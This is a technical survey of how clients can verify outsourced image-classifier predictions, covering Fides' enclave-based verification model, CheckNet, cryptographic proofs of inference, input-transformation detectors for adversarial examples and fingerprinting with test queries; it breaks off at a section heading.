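The loss is smallest when the verification model's output $v$ equals $\alpha s + (1-\alpha)y$, a mix of the service model's output $s$ and the true label $y$. The weight $\alpha$ starts high, so that the verification model first imitates the service model, and falls during training. Suppose the service model mistakes a cat for a dog and returns $(0.30, 0.60, 0.10)$ for cat, dog and truck. With $\alpha = 0.8$, the target is $(0.44, 0.48, 0.08)$, which still favors dog. Lowering $\alpha$ to $0.2$ changes it to $(0.86, 0.12, 0.02)$, which favors cat. A lower $\alpha$ makes the verification model more accurate, but every mistake the model corrects becomes a natural disagreement with the service model.

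The omitted detail is a temperature, $T$. Standard distillation divides the networks' raw scores by $T$ before converting them to probabilities, which flattens the probabilities. The formula in the Fides paper instead divides the finished probability $v_i$ by $T$, which only adds a constant to the loss and doesn't flatten the probabilities, so the standard form is safer to implement.

The stopping rule also needs correcting, because the printed Algorithm 1 does not match the prose. According to the prose, training should stop once the verification model's accuracy exceeds $\lambda$ times the service model's. The printed loop continues while $\mathrm{Acc}(F_S) \ge \lambda\,\mathrm{Acc}(F_V)$, where $F_S$ is the service model and $F_V$ the verification model, so it applies $\lambda$ to the wrong model's accuracy. The condition should be $\mathrm{Acc}(F_V) \le \lambda\,\mathrm{Acc}(F_S)$. For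 a service model with 93.77% accuracy and $\lambda = 0.95$, the corrected loop stops when the verification model passes 89.1%, while the printed loop stops only when it passes 98.7%. With $\lambda = 0.9$, the printed threshold rises to an impossible 104%, so training would continue until no frozen layers were left.

The last step, dynamic range quantization, converts 32-bit weights to 8-bit integers without further training. For example, if the largest weight in a layer is 0.635, the provider can store every weight as a multiple of 0.005. A weight of 0.1234 becomes the integer 25, which the program reads back as 0.125. This reduces the space the weights take up to a quarter but introduces small rounding errors.

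In an initial assessment, Kumar and colleagues found that greedy distillation gave higher accuracy than distilling from scratch or ordinary fine-tuning. Each pass through the data took about as long as one in fine-tuning. The total saving also depends on how many passes the small network needs, which in turn depends on $\lambda$.

### How close the two models are

Kumar and colleagues paired a large and a small network from each of three families. In each cell, the service model comes first and the verification model second:

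| Model pair | Parameters (millions) | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-100 accuracy | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152, ResNet-50 | 60.4, 25.6 | 93.77%, 93.38% | 76.99%, 77.31% | 73.01%, 70.65% |
| DenseNet-201, DenseNet-121 | 20.2, 8.1 | 94.93%, 95.30% | 78.69%, 76.13% | 73.32%, 69.74% |
| EfficientNet-B7, EfficientNet-B0 | 66.7, 5.3 | 96.74%, 96.91% | 83.79%, 83.41% | 79.73%, 72.16% |

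The EfficientNet verification model has about a thirteenth of its service model's parameters, while the other two verification models have about two fifths. In three of the nine cases, the verification model is more accurate than the service model, so a client might not need the service model. On ImageNet, the hardest of the three datasets, the verification model is always less accurate, by 2.4 to 7.6 percentage points.

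These accuracies limit how often the models can disagree without an attack. Their rate of disagreement must be at least the difference between their accuracies, and they can disagree only on pictures that at least one of them gets wrong. For EfficientNet on CIFAR-10, the models therefore disagree on between 0.2% and 6.4% of pictures without an attack. On ImageNet, the range is 7.6% to 48.1%. Two models with equal accuracy may still make different mistakes, so a provider who wants few such disagreements would do better to decide when to stop training by the rate of agreement than by accuracy.

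### From deployment to two vectors

To offer a service, an edge server reports its memory, enclave memory and bandwidth to the provider. The provider sends back the service model, an encrypted verification model and the configuration files that SGX uses to check what it loads. The server starts an enclave and loads the encrypted model into it. The enclave then opens a channel to the provider using RA-TLS, which combines remote attestation with TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic. Once the provider confirms that it is communicating with the right enclave, it sends the decryption key to the enclave, so the server's operator stores the verification model without ever holding the key.

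When the client downloads the application, the provider gives it four reference values: a hash of the enclave's code and starting data, the identity of the signer, a product number and a security version. To classify a photograph, the client finds a server that offers the service and opens its own RA-TLS channel to the enclave. If the enclave's attested values match the reference values, the client sends the photograph. In Kumar and colleagues' experiments, the enclave passed a copy to the service model, but the client could also send the photograph to each model separately.

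The verification model's vector returns through the RA-TLS channel, but the service model's vector may return over an insecure connection. Someone on the network could read or rewrite the service model's vector, but rewriting it amounts to prediction switching, which the client's detector already has to catch.

### How long the check takes

Kumar and colleagues timed the server side on an Intel Xeon Platinum 8352Y at 2.2 GHz with 256 GB of memory and 64 GB of enclave memory. The weights of their largest service model take up about 0.27 GB, so the enclave could easily have held it, and the reason for using a smaller model on this machine is speed. The times do not show how Fides would perform on the laptops and phones they have in mind as servers.

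With ResNet and EfficientNet, the verification model took far less time inside the enclave than the service model did inside or outside it. With DenseNet, the verification model took 0.178 seconds longer than the unprotected service model. Kumar and colleagues attribute this to weaker compression, but DenseNet's parameter count shrank slightly more than ResNet's, so something else must have contributed.

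The Fides paper also compares its system with two earlier ones. One of them, Chiron, runs the entire service model inside an enclave, and Fides was between 1.73 and 25.7 times faster. At the lower end, Fides takes only about 42% less time than Chiron. In exchange, the client gets a statistical check, whereas an intact enclave running the full model would give it the genuine answer.

Slalom lets an untrusted processor do the matrix multiplications, which make up most of a network's computation, and checks them with Freivalds' algorithm. To check that $AB = C$, the algorithm picks a random vector $r$ and tests whether $A(Br) = Cr$. If $C$ is wrong, the two sides will almost certainly differ. For matrices with a thousand rows and columns, the test takes about three million multiplications, compared with a billion for computing $AB$ directly.

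Fides was 4.8 to 26.4 times faster than a Slalom-style check of every matrix multiplication. Kumar and colleagues implemented only the verification part of Slalom and ran its checks one after another, which they acknowledge partly explains the gap. But they left out the time Slalom takes to enter and leave the enclave, which favoured Slalom. The comparison therefore does not show how Fides would perform against an optimised Slalom.

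The client needs little computation to run the detection and re-classification networks. Each took less than 260 microseconds on the slowest of three devices, one with a small ARM processor, one with a phone chip and one with a desktop processor. When the networks receive whole prediction vectors, detection takes about 13.5 times as long for ImageNet as for CIFAR-10 because the vectors are longer. A version that receives only the cross-entropy avoids this increase. The Fides paper reports that this version takes 0.076% of the ImageNet time, which would mean doing some 66,000 multiplications in at most 0.2 microseconds, so the intended figure was probably 7.6%. That would be close to the ratio of the CIFAR-10 time to the ImageNet time.

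### If the enclave fails

Fides depends on the operator being unable to interfere with the enclave. Because of physical attacks published in 2025, a client can no longer assume this when the operator has physical access to the machine.

In Fides, almost anyone may own the server, so the client needs assurance that the enclave is genuine and its results are unaltered. An operator who could alter those results, or pass off an ordinary program as an enclave, would control both vectors and could return the same wrong class twice with nearly identical probabilities. The divergence would then be close to zero, and no detector that relies on the two vectors could detect the attack.

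Other recent designs share this dependence. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents AFTune, a system in which the provider runs the full model on ordinary hardware and commits to intermediate results by sending the client their hashes. An enclave later recomputes randomly chosen blocks of layers and compares the results. The enclave checks the real model and needs room for only one block at a time, but Jin and colleagues treat attacks on the enclave as out of scope.

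A client could avoid the problem by running the verification model on its own device. At eight bits per weight, EfficientNet-B0 takes up about 5 MB and ResNet-50 about 26 MB. Running the verification model would take more computation than running the detector, and Kumar and colleagues did not time the verification models on client hardware. The provider would also have to give every client a distilled copy of its service model.

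### Second opinions without an enclave

CheckNet needs no special hardware because the model's owner does the checking. One of its two parts, HashCheck, gives the owner a second, smaller prediction. A fixed random function converts the returned vector into a string of, for example, 64 bits, and a small network learns to predict the same bits from the picture alone. The owner computes both strings and rejects the answer if too many bits differ. For AlexNet on CIFAR-10, this takes about 1% of the arithmetic used for classification and 2.9 kB of extra communication.

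The other part, CrossCheck, compares the owner's secret groups of outputs with one another. Comiter and colleagues tested 100 outputs arranged in 30 overlapping groups of ten. A replayed answer passes CrossCheck because its groups agree, so HashCheck has to catch it. With AlexNet, the AUC was 0.99 against random answers, 0.97 against changed classes and 0.87 against replays.

The mathematical guarantees rest on assumptions that can fail. Comiter and colleagues calculate the chance that a guess passes HashCheck by treating each bit as a coin toss. If the owner tolerates 16 wrong bits out of 64, a guess passes about once in 26,000 tries. But if the client sends a picture of a cat, a replayed answer to another cat picture may have most of the right bits, so the calculation does not cover replays. The proof for CrossCheck assumes that the groups have fewer places in total than the network has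 outputs. The tested version had 300 places and 100 outputs, so the proof does not apply to it.

Liu, Chen and Chen (2018), in *Less is More*, also compare the output vectors of two models, but they train the second on only some of the original training pictures. They reasoned that unusual pictures, such as badly written digits, help a model to generalise but make it more sensitive to adversarial examples. For MNIST, they trained a network on digits from 340 computer fonts and discarded the handwritten digits that it could not recognise with high confidence. At the strictest setting, this left 30,618 of the 60,000 training pictures. They trained the second model on those and measured the KL divergence between its output vector and the original model's.

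They set the cut-off so that the detector accepted 98% of untouched digits. It caught at least 95% of the examples made with the Carlini-Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest change that fools a model. Against an iterated form of FGSM, the detection rate was 33.8% after five steps, 85.5% after ten and 96.3% after fifteen. The second model correctly classified 99.8% of the five-step examples that the detector missed, so the low detection rate did little harm. The detector missed few fifteen-step examples, but the second model misclassified nearly all of them.

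Removing training pictures makes the second model react differently to an attack. This detector can therefore work on pictures perturbed before the client sends them, which Fides may miss. The client would still need somewhere safe to run both models, and the second is as large as the first. The evidence is limited to digits. On photographs of house numbers, the detector caught 94.67% of Carlini-Wagner examples but also flagged 6% of untouched pictures. Liu and colleagues left the problem of attackers who know the method to future work.

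### Exact and cryptographic checks in 2026

All these detectors judge whether an answer looks plausible, whereas a cryptographic proof can establish that the agreed model produced it. Kumar and colleagues considered such proofs too slow for real-time use, citing 88.3 seconds to prove one run of VGG16, an image classifier. Proofs have since become much faster, although most of the new figures are for language models.

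The provider first publishes a commitment, a short fingerprint that fixes the model's weights without revealing them. It then represents the computation as a large set of equations and proves that it knows intermediate values that satisfy them all. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes the sumcheck protocol, which many of these systems use for matrix multiplication. The protocol reduces a claim about a sum of a million terms to about twenty rounds of random challenges, and a cheating provider will almost certainly fail one of them. Checking the proof takes little computation, but producing it takes a lot because the provider has to account for every intermediate value in a form of arithmetic that AI chips are not built for.

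FlashProve, which Anthropic released in November 2026, proves that an answer came from Llama 4, a language model with 400 billion parameters, without revealing the weights. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports a speed of about 110 tokens per second on one H100 graphics processor. An earlier prover needed 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens from the same model, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026). FlashProve's speed counts every token the prover processes, including the prompt. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, points out that a proof under the default settings checks only the one token that follows a 1,024-token text.

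Solberg's own system, Sable, proves every token of a reply. Like FlashProve, it replaces the model with a version that uses only whole-number arithmetic, because floating-point results can vary between machines. The proof applies to that version, so the provider must serve it instead of the original. On a standard test text, Sable's version chose the same next token as the original model at 86.3% of positions. A classifier converted this way might also change some of its predictions.

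*Maverick* (Merbaum, Raeisi and colleagues, 2026) avoids proofs by extending Freivalds' idea. For a single vector, the original check saves no work, because combining all the rows of the matrix takes as much work as the multiplication. Maverick's client combines only a few randomly chosen rows. This alone would usually miss a single wrong number, so the method first applies an error-correcting code that spreads any error across many entries. If an error affected at least a tenth of the encoded entries, a check of 100 random ones would miss it about once in 38,000 tries. The server does only its normal multiplications, and the client computes the remaining steps itself. The method requires public weights and sends a lot of data. Merbaum and colleagues tested it over a connection of one gigabit per second.

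A faster option is to check a random sample of the computation. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues have the server commit to all its intermediate values. The client picks a random output and follows a random path back to the input, recomputing each unit on the way. On the language model Llama-2-7B, the commitment took 5.8 milliseconds, while zkLLM, a full proof system, took 388.3 seconds on the same machine.

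The formal guarantee covers only a server that runs a substantially different model. Prediction switching is harder to catch, because if the server runs the right model but alters two of a thousand class scores, a random path starts at one of them only 0.2% of the time. A client worried about this attack should start its paths at the highest-scoring classes.

| Method | What a successful check supports | Reported cost | Main requirement |
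|---|---|---|---|
| Fides | The answer is plausible given a smaller model's answer | One run of the smaller model; under 260 microseconds for the client's detector | A secure enclave |
| CheckNet | The answer fits the picture and its redundant parts agree | HashCheck: about 1% of the classification's arithmetic | An owner who can modify the model |
| Anchuri and colleagues | The server did not use a very different model | 5.8 ms to commit; 12.4 ms to check; 3.4 MB | A trusted commitment to the weights |
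| Merbaum and colleagues | The multiplications are correct, with a tiny chance of error | Almost no extra server work; a laptop received 7 to 15 tokens per second from Llama 4 | Public weights and a fast connection |
| Sable | The whole-number model produced the whole reply | 41 to 50 times the computing time; 19 s to check; 135 MiB for 4,096 tokens | In practice, public weights |
| FlashProve | The whole-number model produced the checked token | 72 to 94 times the processor time; 17 to 21 s to check; 18.8 MB | At most 1,024 tokens |

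Xia and colleagues warn that performance figures from different systems are not directly comparable, since hardware, security levels and input lengths differ. The figures apply even less well to image classifiers, which use each weight at many positions in a picture. If a proof did take 40 to 90 times as long as the classification, a 100-millisecond classification would need 4 to 9 seconds of proving, plus the time to check the proof. That is too long for a car, but a hospital could wait if it asked for a proof only when a scan was in dispute and used a statistical check for the rest.

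## Comparing the model's answers to an input and to altered copies of it

A client without a verification model can instead query the service model twice. It sends the picture and a flipped, compressed or reconstructed copy, then measures the divergence between the two prediction vectors. A flipped photograph of a cat still shows a cat, so the two answers should be close if nobody has tampered with the picture. If someone perturbed the picture before the client received it, the client's change often weakens the perturbation, and the answers differ.

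Suppose the model returns (0.90, 0.07, 0.03) for cat, dog and truck on an untouched photograph and (0.86, 0.10, 0.04) on its mirror image. The KL divergence, with the original photograph's vector as the first argument, is 0.007. An adversarial version of the photograph might produce (0.05, 0.92, 0.03), and its mirror image might produce (0.70, 0.25, 0.05). The divergence is now 1.05, so almost any sensible cut-off would separate the two cases.

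This method can catch pictures that someone perturbed in advance, which Fides may miss, but it needs an honest server.

### Why alterations weaken a perturbation

FGSM can shift a weighted sum of $n$ inputs by $\varepsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average size of the weights, because all its changes push in the same direction. Flipping the image keeps the size of each change at $\varepsilon$ but moves it to a pixel with a different weight. If the changes then push up or down at random, most cancel, and the shift is typically about $\varepsilon m \sqrt{n}$. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so the shift becomes roughly 55 times smaller. This estimate is rough because a real network computes many connected sums and its weights at mirrored positions may be related. Compression and reconstruction instead leave the pixels in place but discard fine detail, including part of the perturbation.

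The network still recognizes the altered cat because it learned from cats that faced both ways and from pictures of varying quality. Bahat, Irani and Shakhnarovich (2019), in *Natural and Adversarial Error Detection using Invariance to Image Transformations*, tested whether training on flipped copies also makes a network give matching answers to an adversarial picture and its mirror image. They compared two CIFAR-10 classifiers, one trained with flipped copies and one without, and their detector worked about equally well on both. They suggest that such training teaches a network to classify each version correctly, but doesn't force it to give the same answer to both versions of a picture that it gets wrong.

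Some alterations cause false alarms because they change the content, as when a flip turns a handwritten b into a d. The method can also miss attacks. If the attacker has pushed the picture far into the region that the network classifies as dog, a mild alteration may not bring it back. An attacker who knows the alteration can also design the perturbation to withstand it.

### Reconstructing the picture

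An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its input after passing it through a simpler internal representation. In *MagNet*, Meng and Chen (2017) trained autoencoders only on unaltered pictures. They assumed that natural pictures occupy a small region, or manifold, within the space of all possible pixel arrays. An autoencoder that has learned this region should reproduce a natural picture closely and move an adversarial picture back towards that region.

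MagNet first measures the pixel difference between a picture and its reconstruction, and rejects the picture if the difference is large. A client could do this without querying the classifier. Some adversarial examples have a small pixel difference, so MagNet can also send both versions to the classifier and measure the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the answers. If the picture passes, MagNet's reformer replaces it with a reconstruction, and the classifier's answer to the reconstruction becomes the final one.

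Meng and Chen set each cut-off using untouched images, so they needed no examples of attacks. The useful cut-off is the lowest one that keeps the false-positive rate below a limit. They describe choosing the highest, but that would flag nothing.

They also ran into a numerical problem. When the classifier is nearly certain, the two vectors look almost identical, and their divergence is tiny even if the smaller probabilities differ. A temperature $T$ above 1, as used in distillation, makes those differences visible. A client receives finished probabilities instead of raw scores, but it can get the same result by computing

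$$p_i^{(T)} = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

For example, (0.999, 0.0009, 0.0001) and (0.999, 0.0001, 0.0009) have a Jensen-Shannon divergence of 0.0004. Raising the temperature to $T = 10$ changes them to about (0.528, 0.262, 0.210) and (0.528, 0.210, 0.262), and increases the divergence to 0.0028. This rescaling only works if the server doesn't round small probabilities to zero. MagNet used temperatures of 10 and 40 on CIFAR-10. A temperature of 10 was better at detecting examples that the classifier got wrong with low confidence, and 40 was better for those it got wrong with high confidence.

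On MNIST, MagNet used only the pixel difference and the reformer, so a client would send only the reconstruction and need no extra query. On CIFAR-10 it added the divergence detectors, which take one extra query if a single autoencoder serves every purpose. Meng and Chen tested MagNet against FGSM, iterated FGSM, DeepFool (which searches for the nearest class boundary) and the Carlini-Wagner attack. Against three versions of Carlini-Wagner that limit the change to the input in different ways, MagNet succeeded on 92.0% to 99.8% of MNIST examples and 77.5% to 93.7% of CIFAR-10 examples. The classifier got all of these examples wrong without the defence.

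Meng and Chen counted a success if MagNet either flagged the picture or classified it correctly, so these percentages are not detection rates, and a client can't work out from them how often it would receive a usable answer. MagNet also reduced accuracy on untouched CIFAR-10 pictures from 90.6% to 86.8%, partly because it flagged some of them.

The detectors and the reformer complement each other. The reformer can usually correct low-confidence adversarial examples because they lie close to natural pictures, while the detectors catch high-confidence ones, which contain larger changes. Both are weaker at medium confidence. On CIFAR-10, the defense's success rate against one version of the Carlini-Wagner attack dipped in that range, though it stayed above 80%.

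Vacanti and Van Looveren (2020), in *Adversarial Detection and Correction by Matching Prediction Distributions*, argue that training an autoencoder to copy pixels is a mistake. The attacker makes a change that is tiny in the pixels and large in the answer, so an accurate copy may contain the perturbation too. They trained their autoencoder to preserve the classifier's answer instead:

$$\min_\theta \ \mathrm{KL}\big(M(x)\,\|\,M(AE_\theta(x))\big)$$

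Here $M(x)$ is the classifier's prediction vector for picture $x$, and $AE_\theta(x)$ is the autoencoder's output. Training the autoencoder uses only untouched pictures and leaves the classifier unchanged. The output need not resemble the picture and can look like noise to a person. A perturbation designed for the original pixels tends not to work on this very different image.

The same KL divergence is the detection score. If it exceeds the cut-off, the client uses the class that the model gave for the autoencoder's output, so the client needs only one extra query to both detect an attack and correct the class.

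Vacanti and Van Looveren tested Carlini-Wagner, FGSM and SLIDE, an iterated attack that changes only the most influential pixels at each step. The attacker knew the classifier but not the defence. Against Carlini-Wagner and SLIDE, the detection AUC was 0.9992 on MNIST and about 0.984 on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-56 classifier, it was 0.930 for Carlini-Wagner and 0.888 for SLIDE. Both attacks reduced the CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy from 93.15% to zero, and the defence restored it to 80.5% for Carlini-Wagner and 81.6% for SLIDE. Sharpening the probabilities during training with a temperature of 0.5 added about a percentage point.

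With an autoencoder trained to copy pixels, the restored accuracy was only about 16.5%. Vacanti and Van Looveren present this as support for their argument, but the perturbation may not have caused the low accuracy. Accuracy varied little between attacks, from 16.2% for FGSM to 16.6% for SLIDE. Their autoencoder reduces each picture to 40 numbers, so its copies were probably too blurred for the classifier to recognise, whether or not the picture had been attacked. In one test, Meng and Chen used only the reformer, a pixel-copying autoencoder with a different design. The classifier then gave the correct class for more than 90% of CIFAR-10 examples, provided the attacker had prepared them against another autoencoder.

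The prediction-matching autoencoder is harder for a client to obtain. Vacanti and Van Looveren write that training needs only pictures and prediction probabilities, but gradient descent on this loss requires derivatives through the classifier, which a client can't compute for a remote model. The provider would have to train and distribute the autoencoder. A client could try training one on a local copy of the classifier, but Vacanti and Van Looveren did not test whether it would work with the original.

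### Flipping and compressing the picture

Simple alterations avoid training altogether. Bahat and colleagues compute $\mathrm{KL}(F(x)\,\|\,F(t(x)))$, where $F$ is the classifier and $t$ flips the picture from left to right. This takes one extra query and a cut-off. They also tried brightening the picture with a gamma correction and zooming in by 5%. Against Carlini-Wagner attacks that accept any wrong class, the AUCs were:

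| Alteration | CIFAR-10, basic network | CIFAR-10, ResNet-32 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal flip | 0.936 | 0.976 | 0.966 |
| Gamma correction | 0.906 | 0.954 | 0.941 |
| Zoom by 5% | 0.932 | 0.974 | 0.964 |

Averaging the scores from several alterations, or taking the largest, worked about as well as using one alteration, so extra queries helped little. The attacker in these tests did not know about the detector. When Bahat and colleagues made the attack produce more confident wrong answers on ImageNet, two older detectors got much worse, while the flip score's AUC stayed close to 1.

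The flip score also rises on ordinary mistakes. On untouched ImageNet pictures, it separated correct from incorrect classifications with an AUC of 0.852. An alarm therefore suggests that the answer is wrong, but it doesn't show that anyone attacked the picture. That is enough for a client that only wants to avoid wrong answers, but not for one that reports attacks or bans suppliers after an alarm.

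*VisionGuard* (Kantaros, Carpenter and colleagues, 2020) compresses the picture as a JPEG, a format that saves space by storing fine detail less precisely. It uses a quality setting of 92, at which people would hardly notice the change. It then computes the KL divergence between the model's answers to the original and the compressed copy in both directions, and keeps the smaller value. For the adversarial cat above, the two values are 1.05 and 1.55, so the score would be 1.05. Like the flip, this method takes one extra query.

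Kantaros and colleagues also ran MagNet on the same pictures. They could not test it on ImageNet, because training an autoencoder for it had not finished after two weeks. Some of the AUCs were:

| Attack and setting | MNIST: VisionGuard, MagNet | CIFAR-10: VisionGuard, MagNet | ImageNet: VisionGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, 0.01 | 0.616, 0.584 | 0.841, 0.843 | 0.897 |
| FGSM, 0.2 | 0.571, 0.516 | 0.769, 0.855 | 0.998 |
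| PGD, 0.01 | 0.937, 0.875 | 0.937, 0.939 | 0.945 |
| PGD, 0.04 | 0.798, 0.767 | 0.892, 0.934 | 0.984 |
| Carlini-Wagner, −2 | 0.963, 0.957 | 0.872, 0.900 | 0.979 |
| Carlini-Wagner, 2 | 0.947, 0.960 | 0.848, 0.889 | 0.856 |

The FGSM and PGD settings limit the change to each pixel, and the Carlini-Wagner setting is probably the confidence of the wrong answer. VisionGuard worked best on the large ImageNet pictures and was little better than guessing against strong FGSM on MNIST. Carlini-Wagner examples with higher confidence were harder for it to detect. A strong perturbation may survive light compression more easily than a flip, because compression changes each pixel only slightly while a flip moves nearly all of them.

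These AUCs are hard to compare with those for the flip score because Kantaros and colleagues count every attacked picture as one to detect, even if the classifier still got it right. They also count untouched pictures that the classifier got wrong. Weak attacks on MNIST often failed, which may partly explain the low scores there.

Checking an ImageNet picture took 0.08 seconds on average. Random noise, such as dust on a lens might produce, did not set off the detector. Its AUC for telling noisy pictures from clean ones was between 0.45 and 0.55, about the same as guessing. Rotating the picture or reducing its number of colour levels gave poor results, so not every harmless alteration is useful.

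### Newer tests of the same idea

*Pulling Back the Curtain* (Mizrahi, Lapid and Sipper, 2025) presents a detector called U-CAN. It attaches small networks to a classifier's intermediate layers and trains them to pull features of the same class together and push different classes apart, which makes an adversarial example stand out. It needs only one pass through the classifier. A client that receives only prediction vectors can't use U-CAN because the client has no access to the intermediate layers. The paper also tests five detectors that such a client could use, since they need only the model's answers.

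AEAE and DCTFF extend the ideas above. AEAE runs an outlier-detection algorithm on two values: an autoencoder's pixel error and the KL divergence between the model's answers to the original picture and to the autoencoder's reconstruction. DCTFF uses the discrete cosine transform, on which JPEG is based, to remove weak frequency components from the picture, and compares the model's answers before and after. Feature squeezing makes the same comparison after reducing colour levels or smoothing the picture. ShuffleDetect repeatedly rearranges square patches of the picture and counts how often the class changes. SAD flags answers with a low top probability.

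Mizrahi and colleagues used CIFAR-10, a collection of mammal photographs in 45 classes and six classes from ImageNet. For each, they attacked two convolutional networks and a vision transformer, a newer type of classifier, with PGD, Carlini-Wagner and AutoAttack, which combines several attacks. They report the F1 score:

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

$TP$ is the number of attacked pictures that the detector flags, $FP$ the number of untouched pictures it flags, and $FN$ the number of attacked pictures it misses. If half the pictures are attacked, a detector that flags everything scores 66.7%. Many scores in the paper lie between 66.4% and 66.7%, which suggests that half the pictures in the sets were attacked and that the detectors in those cases did no better than flagging everything.

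Some scores are much lower, including several of zero. This is odd, because Mizrahi and colleagues chose the cut-off that gave the highest F1 in each test, and a cut-off that flags everything should always have been available. Their search probably left it out. The fourth column below replaces every score under 66.7% with 66.7% before averaging:

| Detector | Extra queries | Average F1 | Adjusted average | Seconds for eight pictures |
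|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAD | None | 48.4% | 76.6% | 0.8 |
| Feature squeezing | One per altered copy | 74.6% | 81.5% | 3.2 |
| AEAE | One | 88.9% | 88.9% | 4.6 |
| DCTFF | One | 86.4% | 86.6% | 1.4 |
| ShuffleDetect | About 100 | 65.3% | 76.9% | 70.8 |
| U-CAN with DNR | None, but needs internal layers | 90.1% | 90.1% | 0.8 |

DNR is an older detector that U-CAN supplies with better features. The times are averages of the nine individual measurements on one processor thread. For AEAE, the paper gives an average of 1.6 seconds, which does not match its own measurements. The number of queries for ShuffleDetect is an estimate based on its running time, which is about 100 times that of a single pass.

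Access to the internal layers therefore gave little average improvement over AEAE, which a client could run with one extra query. But the differences were large in some tests. With ResNet-50 on the ImageNet pictures, AEAE scored 66.8% against Carlini-Wagner, no better than flagging everything, while DCTFF scored over 94%. With VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 and the larger of the two attack strengths, AEAE scored 83.7% against the same attack and DCTFF only 61.7%. A client should test an alteration on the service it uses, because one that works well elsewhere may not work there.

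AEAE was also sensitive to the size of the perturbation. On ResNet-50 with ImageNet, its score against AutoAttack fell from 94.9% to 70.6% when the largest permitted change to a pixel was halved, while DCTFF's score rose slightly. SAD did surprisingly well on vision transformers, scoring at least 80% in every test, but failed almost completely on VGG-16.

A client should expect lower scores than these. Choosing the best cut-off for each attack requires knowing which pictures the attacker changed, but the client must choose one cut-off before knowing the attack. AEAE's advantage also disappeared when the attacker took the detector into account.

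Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Deep learning models are vulnerable, but adversarial examples are even more vulnerable*, cover part of the picture with a small square, move the square across it and query the model at each position. They average the entropy of the answers:

$$\bar H(I) = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n} H(p_i)$$

Here $p_i$ is the prediction vector with the square at position $i$, and the entropy $H$ uses base-2 logarithms. Adversarial examples had a higher average entropy, meaning the model's predictions became less certain when the square hid part of the picture. On CIFAR-10 with nine attacks, the reported accuracy was over 62% in most cases and 96.5% at best.

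The method needs one query for each of the $n$ positions. Entropy doesn't measure changes of class. If half the positions give 98% for cat and the other half 98% for dog, every answer has low entropy even though the predicted class changes. Measuring each answer's divergence from the original answer would reveal these changes. Since the client already has the answers, it could compute both measures without more queries.

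### Detectors that need more than two answers

Some recent detectors avoid extra queries by examining only the picture. *FeatureLens* (2025) describes each picture with 51 numbers and passes them to a small classifier. It never runs the service model, so a client could use it before sending the picture, but it can't show whether a suspicious picture would fool that model.

*A Statistical Method for Attack-Agnostic Adversarial Attack Detection with Compressive Sensing Comparison* (2025) also compares answers to a picture and an altered copy, but it uses two networks. The first receives the original picture. The second, which is nearly identical but has been trained further on compressed pictures, receives a compressed copy. The extra training should make the second network more reliable on compressed copies of unattacked pictures. The client would need to get this network from the provider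 and have somewhere to run it, which removes the main advantage of querying one model twice.

Most of the other new detectors read the classifier's internal state. *NeuroTrace* (2026) records how activations (the values a network computes between input and output) change from layer to layer. *GraphRectify* (2026) also works with intermediate representations and tries to transfer a detector from one network to another. *KoALA* (2025) measures the KL divergence between a picture's internal feature vector and the average vector for each class, so a client could use it only if the service returned those features. A provider could run any of these detectors and warn the client, but the client would then have to trust the warning as well as the answer.

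*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) reports AUCs of 0.982 for PGD and 0.972 for AutoAttack with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, but only 0.880 for FGSM and 0.888 for Square, an attack that uses no gradients. The method probably also needs the model's weights, because it is designed to detect differences in the mechanisms inside the network.

*AdvScan* (2026) treats the model as a black box and measures the power the device uses while classifying. It is intended for small devices with licensed models, where the extra passes that compression-based detectors need would cause too much delay. The method needs a power sensor attached to the device, which the device's owner can add but a remote client cannot.

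## Checking the deployed model with test queries

A client can also test the deployed model by sending pictures for which it already has the original model's answers. If the deployed model answers differently, someone has probably altered or replaced it. The provider can supply the pictures and answers. A client without the provider's help can record answers on its first day of using the service, but it will detect only changes made after that.

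The test pictures can be ordinary ones, or the provider can construct pictures whose predicted class flips when the model changes slightly. Constructed pictures require fewer queries but have their own weakness.

### Pictures built to flip

Suppose a simple classifier computes $a - b$ from two features of a picture and answers cat if the result is positive and dog otherwise. An attacker changes the weight on $b$ from −1 to −1.05. A picture with features (3, 1) scores 2 before the change and 1.95 after, so the answer is still cat. A picture with features (2, 1.95) scores 0.05 before and −0.0475 after, so the answer changes to dog. The second picture is a better test because it lies close to the boundary between the classes.

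Gao, Cheng and Yin (2024), in *A Survey of Fragile Model Watermarking*, trace this approach to sensitive-sample fingerprinting, which He, Zhang and Lee introduced in 2019. It starts from an approximation for a small change $\Delta W$ in the weights $W$:

$$f(x; W + \Delta W) \approx f(x; W) + \nabla_W f(x; W)\cdot\Delta W$$

Here $f$ is the model's output for picture $x$. Unlike FGSM, sensitive-sample fingerprinting uses the gradient with respect to the weights and adjusts the picture to make that gradient large. A small change to the model then has a large effect on the output.

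Many services return only the predicted class, so later designs use pictures whose predicted class is likely to change if the model is modified. PublicCheck (2023) uses a generative model to alter a real picture gradually until the prediction changes, and keeps pictures from near that point. MiSentry (2024) builds a collection of modified models and searches for pictures on which they disagree most with the original. Steep-boundary fingerprinting (2025) looks for pictures whose top few raw scores are large and nearly equal. Large scores help because a 1% change in one score separates two classes by 0.1 if both score 10, but by only 0.01 if both score 1.

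A test picture on one side of a decision boundary may not reveal a change that moves the boundary away from it. The survey describes a 2024 design that uses pairs of pictures, one on each side, to detect movement in both directions. Most of these designs need the model's weights, so the provider has to construct the pictures. One exception trains a picture generator using only the model's outputs, but the training can be unstable.

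### The query budget

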